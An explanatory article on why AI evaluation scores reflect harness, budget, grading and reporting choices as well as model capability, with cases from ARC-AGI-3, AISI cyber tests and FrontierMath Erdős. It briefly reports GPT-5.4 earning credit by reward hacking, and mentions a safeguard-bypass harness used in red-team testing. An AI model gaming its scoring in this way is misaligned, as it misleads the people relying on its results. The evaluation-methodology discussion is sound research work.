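# Telling evaluator limits apart from model capability in AI evaluation results

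## What an evaluation score measures

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator from the developer, an outside organisation or a government gives a model a set of tasks, grades the results and usually publishes a score. Other people then use the score to make decisions. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for instance, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are among the indicators for classing a model as a systemic risk. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that such a classification may mean nothing if the benchmark fails to capture the risk.

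An evaluation score depends on the evaluator's time, tools, access and freedom to publish, as well as on the model. Two evaluators can therefore report very different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, published two headline scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players.

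The harness differed. A harness is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control loop. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and when a conversation grows long it uses compaction, which replaces earlier material with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

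| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline numbers are each harness's best result. The Standard harness scored 62.7% at maximum effort, and the adapter scored 99.9% at high effort. Extra spending does not explain the gap, since the adapter run cost $18,817 and the Standard run cost $26,098.

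ARC Prize's two harnesses measure different things, so neither gives the "true" score. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface that favours no provider, and it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the context-management features its own developer built for it.

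A comparison that spread widely after the launch mixed results from two harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large lead of 55 points over Sol. The other 37 points of the reported 92-point gap came from the change of harness, not from Astra being a better model than Sol.

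### Capability and performance

Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because infants and animals cannot report what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence and performance. Competence, a term from the linguist Noam Chomsky, is a system's underlying knowledge. Performance is how the system behaves when someone prompts it to use that knowledge. Performance constraints, such as limited memory or clumsy hands, can stop a creature from showing what it knows.

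When experimenters showed infants small puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated unsupported, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. This test, which did not depend on motor control, revealed knowledge of gravity that is hidden in infants' ordinary behaviour, since they drop their favourite toys without any sign of expecting them to fall.

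Sometimes a subject still fails when given a better test. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak English, but the shape of their vocal tract might be the whole reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, this result strengthened the case for a real difference in competence between chimpanzees and humans.

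GPT-5.6 Sol's record on ARC-AGI-3 looks much like the infants' case. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games with the official harness. OpenAI staff read its attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, the same model scored 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. This is OpenAI's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in the higher number. However, later runs of Astra by ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, show an effect in the same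 direction.

Firestone's argument also applies to the humans in the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3. A reader could easily assume that the ordinary human score is 100%, because ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Sol's 38.3% is modestly below the estimated human average, while 13.3% is far enough below it to look like the score of a different kind of mind.

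Competence is the wrong notion for AI evaluation in one respect. It is an idealised description of what a system knows that leaves out memory and time, but what a language model can do depends heavily on how much of each it gets. Capability is better defined as what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not a given test brings it out. Performance is what the model did in one test setup. The statement "Astra can solve ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete without its conditions, for example that the harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

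### The terms of a score

It helps to write the dependence out. A published result is a function of six things:

*S = f(M, H, B, T, G, R)*

*M* is the exact version of the model, *H* is the harness, and *B* is the budget of text, time and attempts. *T* is the sample of tasks, and *G* is the grading or scoring method. *R* is reporting, meaning which runs the evaluator publishes and which figures accompany them. An artefact is a change in the score, or in the conclusion someone draws from it, caused by any term other than *M*.

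Reporting (*R*) belongs on the list even though it comes after the test, because it alone caused the mismatched comparison of Astra with Sol. Both scores were correct, but the inference from them was wrong. TNW also reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and that the live post gave a higher figure. ARC Prize's results list 98.6% for the adapter run at maximum effort and 99.9% for the run at high effort, so OpenAI may only have switched from one result to the other.

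The terms also interact. Astra's score varied by 45 points across reasoning-effort settings under the Standard harness, but by about 3 points under the adapter. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because no score can exceed 100%. Even so, adding a fixed number of points can't correct for a weak harness, because the correction needed depends on the rest of the setup.

Where do the artefacts come from? Many come from limits on the evaluator, and these limits fall under bandwidth, reach and independence.

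Bandwidth is the evaluator's time, staff and compute, the number of tasks and runs these allow, and the capacity to check outputs. A teacher with two hundred essays to mark in one evening will skim, and this will affect some of the marks. In an AI evaluation, low bandwidth tends to lead to an untuned harness, a small budget, few tasks or unchecked grading.

Reach covers which models, versions, internals, settings and company information the evaluator can examine. Evaluators can only guess about what they can't examine. Reach even affects *M*, because the version tested may differ from the version released. According to TNW, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 results that came from an internal build.

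An evaluator is independent if it can choose tests, draw conclusions and publish without the consent of the party being evaluated. If the seller of a house pays for the survey and can withhold it, buyers will see mostly favourable surveys, even if every surveyor is honest.

These limits can make scores too low or too high. Sol's 13.3% was a missed capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example of a capability wrongly credited. The research organisation METR evaluated GPT-5.4 for its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The first estimate was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating (also called reward hacking), meaning that the model got credit by exploiting the task or its scoring. Without those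 successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator without the staff to read the transcripts would have published the 13-hour figure, and a reader who had learned only that "evaluations understate what models can do" would have wrongly adjusted it upward.

### From a score to a claim

Even a score free of such errors can fail to support the claims people base on it. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish between measurements, evaluations, and claims. A measurement assigns a value, such as 15 correct answers out of 20 olympiad problems. An evaluation is an interpretation of that value in context, such as that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra. A claim goes further, for example that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human. It may concern a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, like accuracy on the questions in a given textbook, or a construct,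 an abstract property like "mathematical reasoning" that they can only approach through indicators. The further a claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. On this view, validity belongs to a claim together with its evidence, so a benchmark that is useless for one claim can be good for a narrower one.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which even experts with doctorates are right only 65% of the time. They consider three claims that someone might make from a high score:

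1. The model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.
2. The model can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields.
3. The model has general reasoning abilities.

They find that, of the three claims based on the same score, only the first is mostly supported. The second would need evidence from more fields and from open-ended questions, and the third would need evidence that GPQA does not contain, such as results on logical puzzles outside science.

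The third claim has a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. ARC Prize was cautious about the same question with Astra. It describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This reservation is about what the benchmark measures, so it would apply even if Astra had scored 99.9% with every harness.

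A result has external validity if it carries over to other settings, above all to real use. OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness is strongest on this point. Its customers get retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a test without them doesn't reflect how people actually use the product. For a similar reason, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) lists strong elicitation among the practices that may promote external validity. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools, settings or training so that a model shows what it can do.

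Internal validity may be the most important type of validity for telling evaluator limits from model capability, though it is not among the five that Salaudeen and colleagues discuss (content, criterion, construct, external and consequential). The term comes from experimental research. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) uses it to refer to the features of a study's design that support causal claims. A design that leaves alternative causes open threatens internal validity. For example, saying that Astra outscored Sol *because it is the better model* is a causal claim, and if the harness changed along with the model, the harness could also have caused the difference.

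The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. Reproducibility means getting consistent results again from the same data, code and conditions. It is useful, but it doesn't protect against artefacts. A harness that discards the model's reasoning will do so on every rerun, so the low score will be reproducible.

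Improving one kind of validity can also weaken another. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* contrasts a study in a real classroom, where pupils switch classes and make the comparison less clear, with a laboratory study whose clean result may hold only in a narrow range of contexts. ARC Prize's Standard harness is similar to the laboratory study. It gives every model the same interface, which makes a difference in scores easier to attribute to the models, but the setup differs somewhat from how people use them.

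### When a fair comparison misleads

The claim an evaluator is testing determines which drawbacks are worth accepting. OpenAI's playbook sorts these claims into three kinds and matches each kind with a setup.

To test capability under strong elicitation, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. A controlled comparison of two systems needs fixed tasks, scoring and budget, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To test whether safeguards (the filters, monitors and blocks around a model) are robust, the evaluator should use the strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of adversary, with the harness as part of the attack. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a harness that carried a reusable bypass pattern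 from turn to turn. Simple prompting would have tested the safeguards against a weaker attacker. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can also mislead, by making an attack seem more likely or more severe than it would be in practice. The playbook leaves open how to test claims about a model's tendencies, such as misalignment.

OpenAI has an interest here too, because its models gain from the features it recommends and it asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline in its own Codex. But the distinction between comparison and capability does not depend on OpenAI's claims alone, since ARC Prize makes much the same distinction with its two questions.

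Astra's 62.7% is a sound figure for one side of a controlled comparison, but it is an artefact when used to estimate how much of ARC-AGI-3 Astra can solve with the features its developer provides, because it is about 36 points too low at the same reasoning effort. So one cannot classify a harness as good or bad, or a score as clean or contaminated, without knowing what claim the score is meant to support.

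It is also doubtful that identical treatment guarantees a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the general point that applying the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Firestone gives an example from research on reward. Experimenters give rodents water and adults money, and they would learn little about how rodents learn by giving both money. The International Network's guide says evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria, but how strictly they standardise prompts and settings should depend on their goal, because a model's result on a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of what it could do.

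The disagreement over ARC-AGI-3 is about whether managing one's own notes is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize thinks a general intelligence should cope with a plain interface. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that removes it handicaps them in a way that has little to do with puzzle games. Both positions seem defensible, and choosing between them partly means deciding what the test should measure. ARC Prize will now report both results under separate labels, which is probably the best approach while the question is open.

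### Why a success counts for more than a failure

Consider the statement that an evaluator of capability usually wants to settle:

(1) Under some harness and budget within the stated conditions, the model can solve this task.

One real success proves (1) for that task. A failure establishes something much weaker:

(2) The model did not solve this task with this harness and this budget.

The evaluator can conclude from (2) that (1) is false only by also assuming that no other permitted harness or budget would have done better. That assumption was false for Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and two settings were enough to show it. A score from a test that may have held the model back is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone how much higher the capability is.

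A failure can still be evidence that a capability is missing if someone has looked hard for a setup that would produce success. Teaching Nim to sign was valuable for this reason. Firestone also gives a machine example, from an older generation of image-recognition networks. Nine of them learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but all nine stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. He checks whether limited answer options or a badly matched task could explain the result, finds that they do not, and concludes that the deficit was real. Failure is stronger evidence of a missing capability when the test has more detection power, meaning that it is more likely to reveal the capability if it exists.

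Successes have this advantage only if they are real, and some of GPT-5.4's were not. A model may also have seen the answer in training, found it online during the test, or guessed correctly on a multiple-choice item. Even a real success may depend on tools as well as the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and patrol simulators for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human testers had no code interpreter.

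One successful attack, within a budget that real adversaries have, is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard holds against them. Even many failed attacks don't establish that claim, because a better harness might have succeeded.

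## Limits on compute and time for each attempt

Evaluators limit the tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result), money or clock time that each attempt can use. When an attempt reaches the limit, the harness stops it and the grader gives it a zero, whether the model was one step from the answer or had made no progress.

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that a value lies beyond some limit. If a patient is still alive when a five-year medical study ends, the researchers know that she survived for at least five years, and it would be a mistake to record her as having died that day. An attempt that stops at a limit of 10 million tokens is similar. The model needed more than 10 million tokens on that attempt, but it might have succeeded with 11 million, or it might not have succeeded with any number. Interpreting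 its score of zero as inability assumes that no number of tokens would have been enough.

### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested how much the budget for each attempt affects results on private hacking tasks. They tested models released before and during November 2025, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns. AISI's harness used compaction to fit long attempts in the model's context window. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, both generations did better with more budget, and the newer models gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator stopping at 10 million would have recorded them as failures.

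The success rate AISI measured rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Later gains therefore take many more tokens, since going from 25 to 50 million adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. AISI cautions that its samples are large enough to show the effect but too small to establish the true success rates, and that it can't say precisely how much of the gain comes from the harness.

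AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. OpenAI reports that in AISI's range evaluation, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. The 59% is the best case, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it is relative or in percentage points. AISI ran Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5 about 15 times each at up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 times each at up to 100 million.

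*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, plotted the results of five models on The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet probably levelled off because it was too weak for the remaining steps, and Mythos probably did because it had already completed most of the 32.

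### A cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Long tasks need more tokens, so a token cap affects them more than short ones, which makes its effect harder to correct for than if it hit tasks at random. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Work that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour's work takes millions, though individual tasks vary a good deal. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

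Token limits matter most for time horizons, where they affect both the estimated level of capability and the estimated speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that frontier models succeed 80% of the time on tasks in its cyber suite that take humans roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours. The trend across the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

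The 14-hour figure is rough because it appears to extrapolate beyond the longest task in the suite, which AISI says takes 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap partly for comparability and partly because, without it, models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. This use of a cap is reasonable as long as readers remember that the resulting horizon applies to a model limited to 2.5 million tokens.

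### Reading a curve of score against budget

The remedy is to publish the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, the curve that McFadyen and colleagues use comes down to

*S(t)* = (number of attempts solved within *t* tokens) / (number of attempts)

Each value is roughly the score an evaluator would have reported if they had stopped every attempt at *t* tokens. One set of long runs therefore also gives the results for all shorter budgets, at least if the model doesn't change its approach based on how many tokens remain.

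McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback from the harness on whether each answer was correct and five without. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from what published evaluations usually allow (the top of the range, where they vary) to the larger budget in the study.

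| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

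The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The two software rows start from budgets of 7.3 and 16 million tokens, so they don't conflict with AISI's statement elsewhere that larger budgets raised performance on the same benchmarks by about 25%. That gain came from increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement occurs below the largest budgets already in use, so a "gain from more compute" means little without the starting budget.

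If the curve is still rising at the right-hand edge, the score is a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues measure the rise over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate *g* is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, *g* is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5. Growth counts as weak when *g* is below 1. By that rule, the scores of all six models were still rising on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and those of all ten models tested on a separate set of short hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million.

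A flat curve is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its limit, or something other than the token cap may have stopped it, such as a turn limit, a timeout or a harness that loses track of earlier work. It helps to check how the failed attempts ended. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens, so many of the failures are censored. On HealthBench none did. Those attempts ended under a rule that stops an attempt after three equivalent answers in a row, so more tokens would probably not have helped, at least in that setup. But McFadyen and colleagues don't conclude that the models had reached their limit in medicine. The automated grader may have been unable to recognise better answers, or the harness may have suited the task badly.

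The cumulative curve can't show whether extra effort does harm, because once an attempt is solved it stays solved, and the curve never falls. To test for harm, an evaluator has to run the model separately at each budget and grade its final answer. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then replaced them with worse ones.

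*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models at different reasoning-effort settings on OpenAI's benchmark of olympiad-style science questions and open-ended research problems. With more effort, GPT-5.2's score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% on the olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the research set. The older model o3 did marginally worse on the research problems at high effort than at medium, which the paper calls surprising but doesn't explain. A single small drop on 60 problems graded by another model is weak evidence that longer reasoning hurts, but it is enough to show that the highest setting isn't automatically the best.

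The reasoning models in that paper also ran at different effort settings, "xhigh" for GPT-5.2 and "high" for the others. GPT-5.2 led Gemini 3 Pro on the olympiad questions by 77% to 76%, and the difference in settings could easily account for that one-point lead.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Beyond a certain difficulty, their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers drew the sweeping conclusion that such models still fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models*, 2025).

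One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and an AI co-author, objected that a model can't write an answer longer than its output limit. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* described this as running out of "paper".

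If the model has to write the list of moves only once, the output limit explains little beyond failures on the tallest towers. The *Comment* estimates 10 tokens per move. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 328,000. A model with room for 50,000 tokens could write out the answer for twelve disks but not for thirteen, even if it did no other working. The *Comment* also considers a stricter reading, in which the model has to write out the whole list at every step. The total then grows with the square of the number of moves, and ten disks already need more than 5 million tokens.

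The *Comment* was a weak source for the argument. Its first version stated that it used 5 tokens per move, but its formulas used 10. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant the paper as a joke and was surprised that people took it seriously. Marcus used this to defend Apple's results in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. The objection could still be correct even though the paper was a joke, and Apple's experiment did have a flaw unrelated to output limits.

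The flaw was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking certain rules. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that Apple's team tested the puzzle with more than five pairs, even though it has no solution for that many when the boat holds three people. The paper's own replication therefore uses only solvable cases. No budget could have turned failures on the unsolvable cases into successes, so those failures weren't censored attempts and give no information about the models.

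The Apple team replied by narrowing its analysis to fewer than six pairs. *The Illusion of Thinking* adds that performance mostly collapses from three pairs onward. Neither objection applies to the collapse at three pairs, because that puzzle is solvable and its 11-move solution fits within any output limit.

The models' reasoning effort is further evidence against explaining the failures by token caps alone. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Willison's (2025) *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, this effort first grew with difficulty and then declined, although the models had enough tokens left. A token cap can't have cut off an attempt that ended well short of it. Some models may have stopped early because they predicted that the full answer wouldn't fit, but that would not explain failures on an 11-move puzzle.

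So the study supports a fairly narrow claim, that several models from early 2025 failed some short, solvable puzzles in that setup. The zero scores on the tallest towers and the impossible crossings can't support a wider claim. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted in The Decoder, questions the harness, asking why anyone should judge a model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots already have.

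### Retries and the cost of a success

A user who fails once can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On average it takes 1/*p* attempts to get a success. If an attempt costs *c* on average, then

expected cost per success = *c*/*p*

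If a model succeeds 5% of the time at $10 an attempt, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. The expected cost of a success is $200. An attacker who gains thousands of dollars from one break-in would pay that, even though a score of 5% looks close to failure.

Picking the best of many attempts works only if the user can recognise a success. An attacker can, because they can see whether an exploit opened the system. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A score based on the best of many answers will overstate how useful a model is to people who can't check its answers.

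Whether many short attempts are better than one long one depends on how the model's successes are spread across tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones, and the formula gives those 25 a 72% chance of at least one success if *p* is 5%. However, *p* in the formula is the success rate on a single task, and the 5% here is an average over many. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 retries leave the score at 5%.

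Whether splitting a fixed budget into several attempts improves scores depends on the kind of task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Ten attempts that each stop early help little on a mathematical problem that needs a long chain of work.

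Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success at several budgets. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop if the aim is to estimate what a success costs. However, the model may be capable of more than it shows at that budget, because it may solve harder tasks only at larger budgets, where the average success costs more.

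### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check the proof. In September, Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt per problem, capped at $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and the other four solved none.

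Every one of the failures ended when the budget ran out, so all of them are censored. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts Astra solved 5 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list what each solution cost:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
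|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

None of the solutions to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost less than $300, so the benchmark's zero on these three clearly reflects the cap. More money didn't help with most of the others. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, at least two at each, and none succeeded. These failures are still censored, since a larger budget might have produced a proof, but they are better evidence of a capability limit than a single $300 attempt. A model may also find a correct argument and then run out of budget while formalising it in Lean. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code.

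Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, which is *c*/*p* with *c* = $300 and *p* = 3%. This is a fair average for the whole set, but it doesn't mean that spending $10,000 on any one problem will probably solve it, because *p* varies widely between problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved and in none of the 172 attempts on the others.

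The run also suggests that a budget can change how a model works as well as when it stops. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 at the real prices. Epoch corrected the score by counting only solutions that really cost at most $300, which removed the $405 disproof of problem 1. But Astra could see its remaining budget during an attempt, and when it had really spent $300, the display still showed about $140 left. Astra might have worked differently if the display had shown that the budget was nearly gone.

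By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The count includes the five problems Astra solved in Epoch's attempts, but also solutions from outside Epoch, so it doesn't show how many Astra could have solved with a larger budget.

### Matching the budget to a user or a threat

There is a serious objection to raising the budget indefinitely to avoid understating capability. If independent attempts each succeed with probability *p* above zero, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, approaches 1 as *k* grows. With unlimited attempts, even a program that types at random would count as able to prove a theorem. A capability that needs more money than anyone will spend is of no practical interest.

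A capability claim should state the budget it assumes, and that budget should match what the person or group in question could spend. If the concern is a lone amateur with a consumer subscription, results at low budgets matter, but for a state or a large criminal group the evaluator needs results at high budgets. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per solve because a low success rate can still matter when an adversary can afford to retry. The same $10,000 may be a small expense for a mathematics institute that wants an important conjecture settled, but out of reach for a hobbyist.

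Such a budget also goes out of date. As AISI notes, token prices fall, so an attack that only a rich organisation can afford this year may be affordable for many more people later. A claim meant to hold for two years should allow for token prices in the second year.

Evaluators may not be able to afford the budget their claim requires. A single attempt is often cheap, but repeated attempts across many tasks are expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most, and some of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100. At $10 each, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model, and one pass through the Erdős problems cost Epoch about $20,000. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs and to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. Until such forecasts are reliable,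 an evaluator who can pay for only 2 million tokens per attempt should claim only to have tested what an attacker with that budget could do.

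## Harness, prompts and elicitation effort

A larger budget helps only if the rest of the setup lets the model use it. A model's score also depends on the service that runs it, the prompt, the tools, how memory is handled, the rules on retries and refusals, and any further training. Elicitation means getting these right, which takes skilled staff time that many evaluators don't have. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that the gains can match those from five to twenty times more training compute. That range covers many techniques and tasks, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how far a particular score understates the model's capability.

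### The service that runs the model

Many evaluators send questions to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. When a developer releases a model for anyone to run, several providers may offer it, and their versions sometimes perform differently.

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied by provider, some more than others. Some providers returned empty replies or cut them off early. Others set output limits too low for the test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needed room for more than 32,000 tokens. When Epoch used Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting didn't arrive correctly, and gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who missed that fault could have concluded that extra reasoning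 doesn't help this model.

Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. It doesn't normally do this for the scores it publishes, but an evaluator who does it by accident will mistake server faults for gaps in the model's knowledge. The problem is worst for new models, which evaluators are in the greatest hurry to test. For example, providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3.

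The programming interface used to call a model can also affect its score. The model developer MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated customer, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common one that most providers support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies were measuring their own products, but evaluators can easily check such claims by running the same tasks through both interfaces.

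### Prompts and answer formats

Epoch also tried different prompts and temperature settings (which control how random a model's word choices are) with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error is about 3 points, so chance could explain the whole range. Epoch also saw similar variation without changing anything. For current reasoning models on simple questions, rewording the prompt probably improves scores very little.

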